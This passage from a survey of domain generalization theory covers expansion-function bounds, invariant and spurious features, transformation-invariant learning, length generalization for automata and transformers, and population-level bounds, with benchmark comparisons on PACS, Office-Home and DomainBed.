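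An *expansion function* $s$ is an increasing function with $s(x)\ge x$ and $s(0)=0$ that tends to 0 as $x$ does. Write $S$ for the set of source domains. A problem is *learnable* if there are an expansion function $s$ and a threshold $\delta\ge0$ such that

$$V(\phi,U)\le s\big(V(\phi,S)\big)$$

for every feature with $I(\phi,S)\ge\delta$. The threshold leaves out features that are stable in the sources only because they record noise.

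For a classifier that uses a single such feature, the guarantee takes one step. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let all classes be equally common in every domain. For each label, moving from one domain to another changes the expected loss by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over labels gives

$$\max_{Q\in U}R_Q(f)-\max_{P\in S}R_P(f)\le V(\phi,U)\le s\big(V(\phi,S)\big).$$

This gap is measured from the largest source risk, not the pooled risk. The table compares $s(x)=2x$ with a function that jumps to 0.5 as soon as the variation exceeds zero.

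| Variation among the sources | Largest rise in error, $s(x)=2x$ | Largest rise in error, $0.5+2x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.502 |

With the first function, a learner can make the guarantee arbitrarily tight by choosing more stable features, but with the second, even an almost perfectly stable feature can fail badly. The definition therefore excludes such jumps. It also excludes the earlier example of digits on red and blue backgrounds, where colour has zero variation across the sources but a variation of 1 across all domains.

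With several features, checking each one separately isn't enough. Two features could each look like a fair coin toss in every domain, but always agree in one domain and always disagree in another. Ye and colleagues therefore use $V^{\sup}$, the largest variation of any linear combination of the features with weights of total length 1. If the final layer of the classifier is linear and the loss is a sum over the labels' scores, the gap is at most a constant times $s(V^{\sup})$. For other classifiers the bound is proportional to

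$$s(V^{\sup})^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the tails of their density, and of its Fourier transform, fall off. With $\alpha=d$ the exponent is 1/4, which turns 0.02 into 0.38 before any constant.

Ye and colleagues' lower bound shows that the gap can be this large. For a broad class of expansion functions with a finite slope above 1 at zero, they construct a learnable problem and consider the classifiers with a given small variation. The one with the lowest source risk has a gap of at least a constant times $s(V^{\sup})$. The problem has one stable feature and one whose mean varies more widely in the new domains than in the sources. The lower bound doesn't exactly match the upper one because it measures variation by a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation.

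On Colored MNIST, the expansion function is a straight line whose slope is the range of colour-flip rates over all domains divided by the range over the training domains. The training domains have rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and the test domain has 0.9, so the slope is $0.8/0.1=8$. For the classifier based on colour, the bound allows the error to rise from 0.2 to 1, and the observed error rises to 0.9. If the training rates were 0.10 and 0.11, the slope would be 80.

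Nobody can verify an expansion function from the sources alone, because it limits how much features vary in domains that supplied no data. Two problems with identical sources can have expansion functions with different slopes, or one can have none. Ye and colleagues plotted about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a benchmark of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. With no threshold on informativeness, some features barely varied among the sources but varied a lot once the held-out style was included, so no expansion function existed. One did exist when they kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15. The plot required labelled images from the held-out style, and its result doesn't extend to a fifth style.

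The theory has still led to practical methods. Ye and colleagues trained 200 networks for each choice of held-out domain, then selected the one with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of its variation. Selecting this way rather than by validation accuracy alone raised average accuracy on the held-out domain from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS.

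Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, reduce variation during training. Their loss pulls each image's features towards a prototype for its class and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Their comparison also includes IRM, which did worse than pooling on two of the three benchmarks:

| Accuracy on held-out domains | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 85.5% | 67.6% | 77.5% |
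| IRM | 83.5% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| HYPO | 88.0% | 71.7% | 78.2% |

### Features that are stable only among the sources

In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang and colleagues treat false stability as a separate term in the risk bound. They divide the features a network has learned into three groups:

- *Domain-invariant* features have the same distribution in every source and every allowed domain.
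- *Spurious invariant* features have the same distribution in every source, but a different one in some allowed domain.
- *Domain-variant* features differ between sources.

They assume that the domain-invariant features alone determine the label, and that the loss is at most $L$ times the prediction error. Their bound, which refines the earlier one based on mixtures of the sources, is

$$R_Q(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{P_i}(h)+L\Big(\tfrac13\theta+\tfrac13\epsilon+\tfrac B3F+\Delta\Big).$$

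Each source $i$ has a weight $\pi_i$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\theta$ depend only on the domain-variant features. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between two sources, and $\theta$ is the distance from the new domain to a set of distributions around the sources. Both measure a shift only to the extent that some available classifier responds to it. $F$ measures how strongly classifiers can respond to the spurious invariant features, and $B$ is the largest change in the density of those features. $\Delta$ is the difference between the domains' labelling rules.

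Alignment, which is training that makes the sources look alike, can remove $\theta$ and $\epsilon$ but not $F$, because the spurious invariant features already look alike across sources. Augmentation, which creates artificial new domains, can reduce $F$. For example, if all source images have a white background, adding images with other backgrounds makes background a domain-variant feature, which alignment can then remove. Augmentation that varies only the domain-variant features leaves $F$ unchanged and may increase $\epsilon$.

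The bound has two weaknesses. $F$ is a maximum over all available classifiers, so it doesn't get smaller when the chosen classifier doesn't use the spurious features. The three groups also depend only on how the features are distributed, not on how they relate to the label. In the earlier example of cats and dogs that swap colours, the distribution of colour doesn't change if there are as many cats as dogs. Colour is then truly invariant by the definition, although Wang and colleagues call it a prime example of a spurious invariant feature, and again only $\Delta$ reflects the failure.

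To test the value of diversity, Wang and colleagues used MixStyle, which blends the style of images from different domains. They counted each blend of sources as a new domain:

| Domains in training | Digits-DG | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no blending) | 62.3% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 79.3% | 62.8% |

The figures are average accuracies on the held-out domain. The gain was largest on Digits-DG, which combines four digit datasets that differ in font, colour and background.

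A second experiment combined MixStyle with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between sources. For most held-out domains, the combination had a smaller gap between held-out and training error than either method alone. With PACS photos held out, the distance penalty increased both the gap and the training error, perhaps because it removed information about the classes. A third experiment trained a classifier to tell the sources apart by their features. The distance penalty made this harder but IRM didn't, which is consistent with IRM's objective of a stable classifier rather than matching feature distributions.

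### When the relation to the label changes

If the relation between the best features and the label differs between domains, a single predictor can't be right in all of them. Suppose $Y=(1+c)z$ plus noise, where $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $c$ is 0.5 in half of the domains and $-0.5$ in the others. Under squared loss, predicting $wz$ adds $(1+c-w)^2$ to the lowest possible risk. The average of this excess over the two kinds of domain is $(1-w)^2+0.25$, so for any fixed $w$ it is at least 0.25, the variance of $c$. Adding a separate term for image style or hospital equipment doesn't help, because it can't change the slope in $z$.

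*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classification with cross-entropy loss. For any predictor that adds a linear function of the content features to a linear function of the style features, the average excess risk is at least a constant times the variance of $c$. The result doesn't cover predictors that multiply style and content features, and a neural network trained on pooled data could learn to do this.

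Their method, LADDER, replaces the assumption of a common rule with a weaker one. Domains with similar distributions of style must have similar prediction rules:

$$d(\eta_P,\eta_Q)\le L\,W(\nu_P,\nu_Q),$$

where $\eta$ is a domain's rule for predicting the label from content and $\nu$ is its distribution of style features. LADDER first learns separate content and style features, and trains one classifier per source on the content. It then takes a batch of unlabelled data from the new domain, finds the $K$ sources closest in style, and averages their classifiers' scores with weights proportional to $e^{-\text{distance}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a chosen constant. The classifiers themselves don't change, but the method can't make predictions for a new hospital until some of its records arrive.

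In the regression example, let the new domain have $c=0.5$. A fixed rule with $w=1$ has an error of 0.25, while a weighted average that gives $c=0.4$ has an error of 0.01. The average's accuracy depends on how well the sources cover the possible styles. Jiang and colleagues bound the expected error in the classifier's weights by several terms, one of which is proportional to $(K/k)^{1/d}$ for $k$ sources and $d$ dimensions of style. With $K=1$ and 100 sources, this factor is 0.1 for two dimensions and 0.63 for ten. The bound applies to the average over randomly drawn domains, so a rare domain with an unusual style can still have a large error.

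The assumption also fails if domains that look the same follow different rules. For example, the hospitals described earlier use different cutoffs for high blood pressure, but their unlabelled records can't show which cutoff each one uses.

Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on two benchmarks. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, and its source domains are years. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 species and 64 source locations. ARM-CML, another method in the comparison, also uses unlabelled data from the new domain.

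| Test accuracy | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 34.6% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 54.1% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% |

On FMoW, most of LADDER's gain came from averaging separate classifiers, and weighting them by style added only half a point. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 30.7% with pooling to 31.5%. On iWildCam, most of the gain came from the weights, but LADDER did less well on rare species there. Its macro F1, a score that counts every species equally, was 11.6, close to pooling's 11.2 and below ARM-CML's 14.7.

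## Domains produced by known transformations or ordered by size

The methods in the last section compare source domains to look for stable features. If we know how new domains can differ from the source, one source domain is enough, because we can produce the new domains ourselves.

### A game between a learner and a transformation

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from a source domain $P$ and a class $\mathcal T$ of transformations, such as rotations, recolourings or permutations of bits. Each transformation $T$ gives an allowed domain $T(P)$, in which $T(x)$ replaces every input $x$ and the labels stay the same. The learner picks the classifier $h$ in a class $H$ that minimizes the largest training error over all transformations:

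$$\min_{h\in H}\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1[h(T(x_i))\ne y_i].$$

Learning under known transformations is a game in which the learner tries to minimize the error and an opponent picks the transformation that maximizes it. Each record can be used for every transformation, so the number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of transformations. Min-max training over given sources has the same form, but it needs separate records from every domain.

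The sample bound rests on one observation. The classifier $h$ is wrong about a transformed record exactly when the composed classifier $h(T(x))$ is wrong about the original one. Write $H\circ\mathcal T$ for the class of all composed classifiers. The standard VC result, applied to this class, shows that a number of records of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

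brings the training error within $\varepsilon$ of the true error for every $h$ and $T$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\hat h$ be the learner's choice, $h^*$ the classifier in $H$ with the lowest worst-case error, $\mathrm{OPT}$ that error, and $\hat R_T$ the training error after transformation $T$. Then

$$\sup_TR_{T(P)}(\hat h)\le\max_T\hat R_T(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le\max_T\hat R_T(h^*)+\varepsilon\le\mathrm{OPT}+2\varepsilon.$$

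For a finite class of transformations, $\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)$ is at most a constant times $\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log|\mathcal T|$. For example, 18 bits have about $6.4\times10^{15}$ permutations, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 53.

Linear transformations don't always enlarge the class of classifiers. Rotating an image replaces each pixel by a weighted average of other pixels, which amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix. If the classifiers in $H$ begin by multiplying their input by an arbitrary matrix, the two matrices combine into one, and $H\circ\mathcal T$ contains no classifier that $H$ lacks. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks as an example, but a convolutional layer can't represent every matrix, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

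Other transformations can require many more records. For any $k$, there is a class $H$ of VC dimension 1 for which $H\circ\mathcal T$ has VC dimension at least $k$, and any learner that must choose from $H$ needs on the order of $k$ records. A learner that may output other classifiers might need fewer.

The bound compares the learner with $\mathrm{OPT}$, which can be high. Suppose the task is to tell 6 from 9, and the new domain may show all images upside down. If upside-down sixes look exactly like nines, and upside-down nines exactly like sixes, a classifier with error $e$ on upright images has error $1-e$ on upside-down ones, so $\mathrm{OPT}$ is 1/2.

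### Pooled training on transformed data

If some classifier in $H$ makes no mistakes under any transformation, the learner can add every transformed copy of every record to the data and use pooled training. This is the common practice of data augmentation. It needs on the order of $(\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ records.

Pooling can fail when no classifier is perfect, because it minimizes the average error over transformations instead of the largest. For example, two classifiers might label ten images, one by colour with one error and the other by shape with four. The new domain may leave the images unchanged, dim them, or swap red and blue.

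| Mistakes on ten images | Unchanged | Dimmed | Colours swapped | Total | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Shape | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.4 |

On the 30 transformed images, pooled training picks colour.

Montasser and colleagues fix this by repeating pooled training and reweighting the transformations after each round. They multiply each transformation's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{error}}$, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In the example, with equal starting weights and $\eta=1$, the first round raises the weight of swapped colours to 0.53. The learner then switches from colour to shape and stays there, much as in the earlier example of min-max training over sources.

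For each input, the final predictor uses the classifier from a randomly chosen round. Its error on swapped colours is $(0.9+9\times0.4)/10=0.45$ after ten rounds and 0.41 after 50.

In general, the worst-case error is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{OPT}$ after $8\ln|\mathcal T|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, given enough records. For permutations of 18 bits and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 29,000 rounds, each of which updates $6.4\times10^{15}$ weights, so the method is practical only for short lists of transformations.

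The list of transformations must also be finite. Suppose every patient is healthy and has a lab value of 5, and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on to that value. Pooled training on any finite number of these transformations may return a cutoff just above the largest training value, which would misclassify patients under the next transformation.

### When the class of transformations is unknown

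A learner that doesn't know which transformations to expect could train against as large a class of them as possible. Under mild conditions, numerical source inputs can be transformed to match any other input distribution. But a large class may include a transformation that no classifier can handle, such as one that blanks out every image, and min-max training then no longer distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones.

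Montasser and colleagues give an example with three transformations. One classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49%, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst-case error of 49%, so min-max training may return either.

A proposed alternative is to choose the classifier whose training error is at most $\varepsilon$ under as many transformations as possible. If some classifier in $H$ has a true error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ under $k$ transformations, then with enough data the chosen classifier has a true error of at most $3\varepsilon$ under at least $k$ transformations. For $\varepsilon=0.03$, the learned classifier in the example has an error of at most 9% under at least two of the three transformations. Its error under the third has no useful bound, so the guarantee covers many domains but not the worst one.

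They also analyse the worst-case excess error, the remedy mentioned earlier for noisy sources, which works better when some transformations simply destroy information.

If the real shift is not in $\mathcal T$, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the new domain resembles one produced by a transformation in $\mathcal T$. If the new domain's joint distribution of inputs and labels is within total variation distance $t$ of some $T(P)$, the error is at most $t$ above the worst case over $\mathcal T$. Without such a limit, a classifier that is accurate under every recolouring may still fail on blurred images. The experiments of Montasser and colleagues add permuted copies of the data when learning functions such as the parity of 18 random bits. Permuting uniformly random bits leaves their distribution unchanged, so these experiments don't test any shift.

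### Nested domains

In the bit-string case, the transformations preserve input length, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model trained on short inputs and used on longer ones. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and others like it. A *hierarchy* is a sequence of finite sets of inputs, $X_1\subset X_2\subset\cdots$, that together contain every possible input. At level $n$, the learner sees the correct label of every input in $X_n$ and has to find the true rule for labeling all inputs, which belongs to a known class $H$.

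New domains may have any distribution of inputs, as long as the true rule labels those inputs. If the learner's rule is wrong about even one input, its error is 1 on a domain that contains only that input. The worst-case error is therefore either 0 or 1.

The labels on $X_n$ identify the true rule in $H$, and so determine the labels at all later levels, if every two rules in $H$ differ somewhere on $X_n$. If two rules agreed on all of $X_n$, the learner would see the same data under both and would be wrong under at least one of them. A finite class always has such a level, because each pair of rules differs on some input, and some level contains one such input for every pair. An infinite class has none, because a finite set $X_n$ has only $2^{|X_n|}$ possible labellings.

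If we can at least list an infinite class as $h_1,h_2,\dots$, the learner can output the first rule on the list that fits the data. Every wrong rule ahead of the true one fails on some input, so the learner eventually settles on the true rule, though it may never have enough data to confirm this. Suppose $H$ contains the rule "no input is positive" and, for each $j$, the rule "only input $j$ is positive". If "no input is positive" is true and comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start, but the data up to any given level can't rule out a positive input at a later one.

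### Training on short strings

In *length generalization*, $X_N$ contains all strings of up to $N$ symbols. The simplest example uses finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string according to the state in which they end. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove that if the true rule is an automaton with at most $q$ states, all strings of length up to

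$$2q-2$$

are enough to identify it.

To see why, we can pool the states of two such automata, at most $2q$ in all, and sort them into accepting and rejecting groups. We then split the groups by whether the automaton accepts or rejects after one more symbol, then after two, and so on. Once a step splits no group, no later step will. Since we start with two groups and can end with at most $2q$, at most $2q-2$ steps split anything. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that, the automata agree on every string.

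For $q=10$ the required length is 18. With two symbols, that means about 524,000 labelled strings.

Training on much shorter strings can fail completely. The rule "accept if the string contains at least nine 1s" needs ten states. On strings of up to eight symbols, it agrees with the rule "never accept", yet the two disagree on practically every random string of 100 bits.

For richer classes, the required length may be impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues conclude that no computable bound exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. If one existed, an algorithm could decide whether two grammars define the same rule by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for context-free grammars.

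Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove the same for C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers, the networks behind language models, can compute. The result holds even for programs with two layers. For transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, a bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long. There are doubly exponentially many strings up to that length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the number of training strings needed to a single exponential.

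Real training data contain only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider fixed-precision transformers that fit $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols perfectly. Let $C$ be a length that is enough to identify the rule when all strings are available, and $s$ the number of different symbols. With high probability, the error on longer random strings is at most

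$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C],$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the networks and the desired confidence. The factor $a(K)$ is a lower limit on the share of training strings that are informative about long ones.

With two symbols and $C=20$, $a(K)$ is zero below $K=20$, so no number of strings gives a guarantee. $a(K)$ is about one in a million at $K=20$ and 0.56 at $K=40$. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000.

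Henry and colleagues tested small transformers on three families of tasks, using strings five times as long as those in training. Training on longer strings greatly reduced the number of training strings needed. But the constants in the bound are too large to give useful figures for real models, and the bound covers uniformly random long strings (with some extensions), not worst-case strings.

Theory also poorly predicts which tasks a trained transformer will solve on longer inputs. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories with experiments and found that none explained the results. Predictions that a task is hard were right more often than predictions that it is easy. Even so, small transformers learned a retrieval task that is hard according to C-RASP, and solved it on longer inputs.

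How well a network copies longer strings than it was trained on depends heavily on how it encodes positions in the text. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, encoded positions by row and column, so that each symbol of the copy lies below its original. One-layer transformers with this encoding copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those in training without a mistake, while standard encodings did far worse. But the encoding relies on line breaks, and without them the networks did not reliably copy longer strings.

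### Why no bound holds for every hierarchy

The bound of $2q-2$ depends on revealing strings in order of length. If the first million strings contain only zeros (0, 00, 000 and so on), the rules "at least nine 1s" and "never accept" agree on all of them, so the learner can't determine from their labels which rule is true.

Yang, Li and colleagues prove that this can happen for any class of more than two rules when there are infinitely many inputs. With only two labels, at least two of any three rules agree on each input, so some pair of the three must agree on infinitely many inputs. A hierarchy can reveal any finite number of these inputs before one on which the pair differs. Until then, whatever the learner outputs is wrong for at least one of the two rules.

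Limiting the complexity of the rules doesn't help either. Given an infinite class of rules that we can list and any function chosen in advance, there is a hierarchy in which the required level grows faster with complexity than that function. A bound for training on short strings therefore doesn't carry over to training on easy proofs and testing on hard ones, even for the same network.

Accepting a small error helps only if we know how much of the new domain the training data cover. If 99% of the new inputs lie in $X_n$, any rule that fits the training data has an error of at most 1%. But if two rules agree on $X_n$ and differ on a share $\Delta$ of the new inputs, the learner's error is at least $\Delta/2$ when the true rule is one of the two, whichever is worse for the learner. The argument is the same as for the child's record that no adult hospital had seen.

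Even with the right hierarchy, the guarantee no longer holds if the true rule is more complex than assumed. A learner that expects at most five states needs data on strings of up to eight symbols. If the true rule is "at least nine 1s", the rule "never accept" fits all of that data, and the learner can't detect the error until it sees longer strings.

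## Domains drawn at random from a population

Every assumption so far describes which new domains can occur. We can instead assume that the source domains and the new domain are independent draws from the same meta-distribution $M$, like hospitals picked at random from a national register. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, trace the analysis of this setting to a 2011 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, who applied it to the automatic labelling of blood cells. Each patient is a domain, the inputs are measurements of single cells, and the label might record whether a cell is a lymphocyte.

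Any domain that $M$ can produce is allowed, and domains may differ in their inputs, their labels or both. A guarantee is still possible because a classifier that fails on many domains would probably fail on some of the sources too.

### Average error over domains

Write $R_M(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim M}[R_Q(f)]$ for the average risk over domains. Suppose $k$ sources supply $n$ records each, and let $\hat R(f)$ be the average loss on all $kn$ records. For a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, Li, Gouk and Hospedales prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

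$$R_M(f)\le\hat R(f)+\Big[2\mathcal R_{kn}+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2kn}}\Big]+\Big[2\mathcal R_k+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}\Big].$$

The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathcal R_m$ measures how well the class can fit noise. To compute it, we attach a random sign to each of $m$ records, find the predictor whose losses correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over all choices of signs. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the complexity shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

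The bracket with $kn$ accounts for the error in estimating the source risks from a finite number of records. The bracket with $k$ accounts for chance variation in which source domains are drawn, and the proof for this term treats each domain as a single data point.

Suppose ten hospitals supply 10,000 records each, and $\delta=0.05$. The square-root term for records is then 0.013, but the one for domains is 1.29, so the bound is above 1 for every classifier. Bringing the domain term down to 0.05 takes about 6,600 hospitals, and extra records per hospital don't help. (The curvature bound described earlier can have a smaller term for the draw of domains.)

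Similar terms bound the excess average risk of pooled training, so its average risk approaches the lowest in the class at a rate of $1/\sqrt k$. Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that anyone who claims a better method should either prove a faster rate or show that the predictors in the class can extrapolate to new domains without more data.

### Specialized methods against pooling

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared specialized methods with pooling on DomainBed, which they had built for the purpose. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), they evaluated 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under one protocol and found that most previously reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their main result, that no algorithm beat carefully tuned pooling by more than 1% on average.

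Li, Gouk and Hospedales think the complexity of the trained model explains much of this. They trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed pre-trained network and varied the penalty on large weights over a wide range. On all six datasets, the penalty that worked best on a held-out domain was stronger than the one that worked best on new records from the training domains. This fits their bound, in which new domains add a second complexity term.

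The researchers then trained small neural networks with pooling and seven specialized methods, using five random settings for each, and measured each trained network's complexity from its weights. Accuracy on held-out domains varied with complexity as much as with the choice of method. Pooling alone, stopped at different points in training, covered about the same range of complexity and accuracy as all the specialized methods together. These results are correlational, because they controlled complexity directly only in the linear case.

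The result also affects how to choose a model's settings. We can measure accuracy on held-out records from the source domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended, or leave out one source domain at a time and measure accuracy there. For linear classifiers, leaving out whole domains usually worked better:

| Dataset | Accuracy, settings chosen on left-out domains | Accuracy, settings chosen on left-out records |
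|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Office-Home | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| Rotated digits | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% |

Later work partly confirms the strength of pooling. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a version of pooling with additional tuning, beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares its method only with a pooling baseline run under the same protocol, because controlled model selection can erase many claimed gains.

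*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. Its experiments kept the pre-trained network fixed to isolate the effect of the training objective, and IRM and pooling both scored 62.2% on PACS in this setup. Pooling reached 85.5% in the HYPO comparison described earlier, so the new method's gain on PACS is over a weak baseline.

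Pre-training makes all these comparisons harder to interpret, because a network's hundreds of millions of pre-training images may include some from the "unseen" domain. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied methods that start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Before any further training, they measured how closely CLIP matched each test image with the name of its class. This score predicted accuracy after training on the source domains. Accuracy was almost zero for some poorly matched images and close to perfect for well-matched ones. The presence of a similar-looking image in the pre-training data was a much weaker predictor.

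Teterwak and colleagues then split five DomainBed datasets by this score. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, sometimes beating a model trained on the held-out domain. Every method did badly on the poorly matched images, where CLIPood, a leading recent method, scored slightly below a combination of two older methods. Much of the recent progress on DomainBed may therefore reflect what the network learned before training on the source domains.

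### From the average to a single domain

A model can have a good average accuracy across domains and still do badly on one of them. In the PACS result above, the average of 74.3% includes 97.1% on photos and 44.6% on sketches.

If the average error over the population of domains is 0.01, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of domains can have an error of 0.20 or more. This limit can't be lowered without more information, because 5% of the domains could have an error of exactly 0.20 and the rest could have no error.

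Li, Gouk and Hospedales use the variance of the error between domains instead. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, a share of at least $1-\gamma$ of the domains satisfies

$$R_Q(f)\le R_M(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{Var}_{Q\sim M}[R_Q(f)]}.$$

If we don't know the variance, we can bound it by $m(1-m)$, the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can have.

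| Share of domains covered | Markov's inequality | Variance bound, variance unknown | Variance bound, standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |

When the variance is unknown, Li, Gouk and Hospedales replace it with the mean, which gives 0.446 in the 95% row. Markov's inequality then gives the lower of the two limits whenever either is below 1, so their version is useful mainly when we know that the error varies little between domains. A small variance among a few source domains is weak evidence of that, and Li and colleagues warn that reducing it in training may not reduce the variance in the population.

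They also argue that whatever works best for the average case should work best for the worst case, because their worst-case bound rises with their average-case bound. In their experiments, the best penalty was very similar for both. But the argument applies to the bounds, not the errors themselves, and the steady and uneven classifiers from the first section show that the average and the worst case can favour different classifiers.

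### Testing one classifier, and choosing among many

We can also aim directly for an error of at most $\tau$ on all but a share $\gamma$ of the domains. If the error of a classifier fixed in advance exceeds $\tau$ on more than a share $\gamma$ of domains, the probability that it stays within $\tau$ on all of $k$ random domains is at most $(1-\gamma)^k$. For $\gamma=0.05$, this falls below 5% at $k=59$. With only three domains, as in training on PACS, staying within $\tau$ on all of them lets us rule out, at the same 5% level, only that the error exceeds $\tau$ on more than 63% of domains.

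A learner that picks the best of many classifiers needs more domains, because one of them may do well on the sources by luck. For 1,000 classifiers, we multiply the probability of such luck by 1,000, and the number of domains needed rises to 194. For infinite classes, a measure of flexibility has to replace this count, as the VC dimension does for ordinary learning.

Dwork, Hu and Shao define such a measure, the *domain shattering dimension*, in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of domains, for an error limit $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$, if for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The dimension $g$ is the size of the largest set of allowed domains that the class can shatter.

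As an example, taken from one of Dwork, Hu and Shao's proofs, suppose each patient has one lab value and each classifier labels a patient ill if the value is at least some cutoff $c$. At each of two hospitals, half of the patients have the value 0, and 10% of those are ill. The other half divide evenly among three values, which are 2 (ill), 4 (healthy) and 5 (ill) at hospital A, and 1 (ill), 3 (healthy) and 4 (ill) at hospital B.

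| Cutoff $c$ | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Does well at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.217 | Both |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.383 | A only |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.383 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.217 | B only |

For $\tau=0.3$ and any margin below 0.083, the four cutoffs shatter the two hospitals, although the VC dimension of cutoffs is 1. We can't tell from results at hospital A alone whether cutoff 1 or cutoff 2 will do well at hospital B.

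### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao answer this for min-max ERM, which minimizes the largest source error. They assume that the learner can estimate every error to within $\varepsilon$, and that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ on essentially every domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains on which the chosen classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is then at most a constant times

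$$\frac{g\log^2k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

With $g=3$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 source domains, this fraction is 0.15 before the constant. Ignoring logarithms, it shrinks as $1/k$, faster than the $1/\sqrt k$ in the bound on average risk. Assuming that some classifier does well everywhere makes the faster rate possible, because the learner can then require success on every source domain.

The proof first shows that the chosen classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every source. The universally good classifier has an estimated error below $\tau-\alpha-\varepsilon$ on each source, so the chosen classifier does too, and its true error exceeds its estimated error by less than $\varepsilon$.

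We still have to rule out a classifier that succeeds on all $k$ sources but fails on more than a share $\gamma$ of the population. If we draw $k$ more domains, such a classifier fails on more than $\gamma k/2$ of them with probability at least 1/2. If we then mix all $2k$ domains and split them at random into halves, the probability that all the failures land in the second half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^k$. Because the class has dimension $g$, it can produce at most $(2k)^{O(g\log 2k)}$ patterns of success and failure on $2k$ domains. Multiplying this count by the probability for a single pattern gives the bound.

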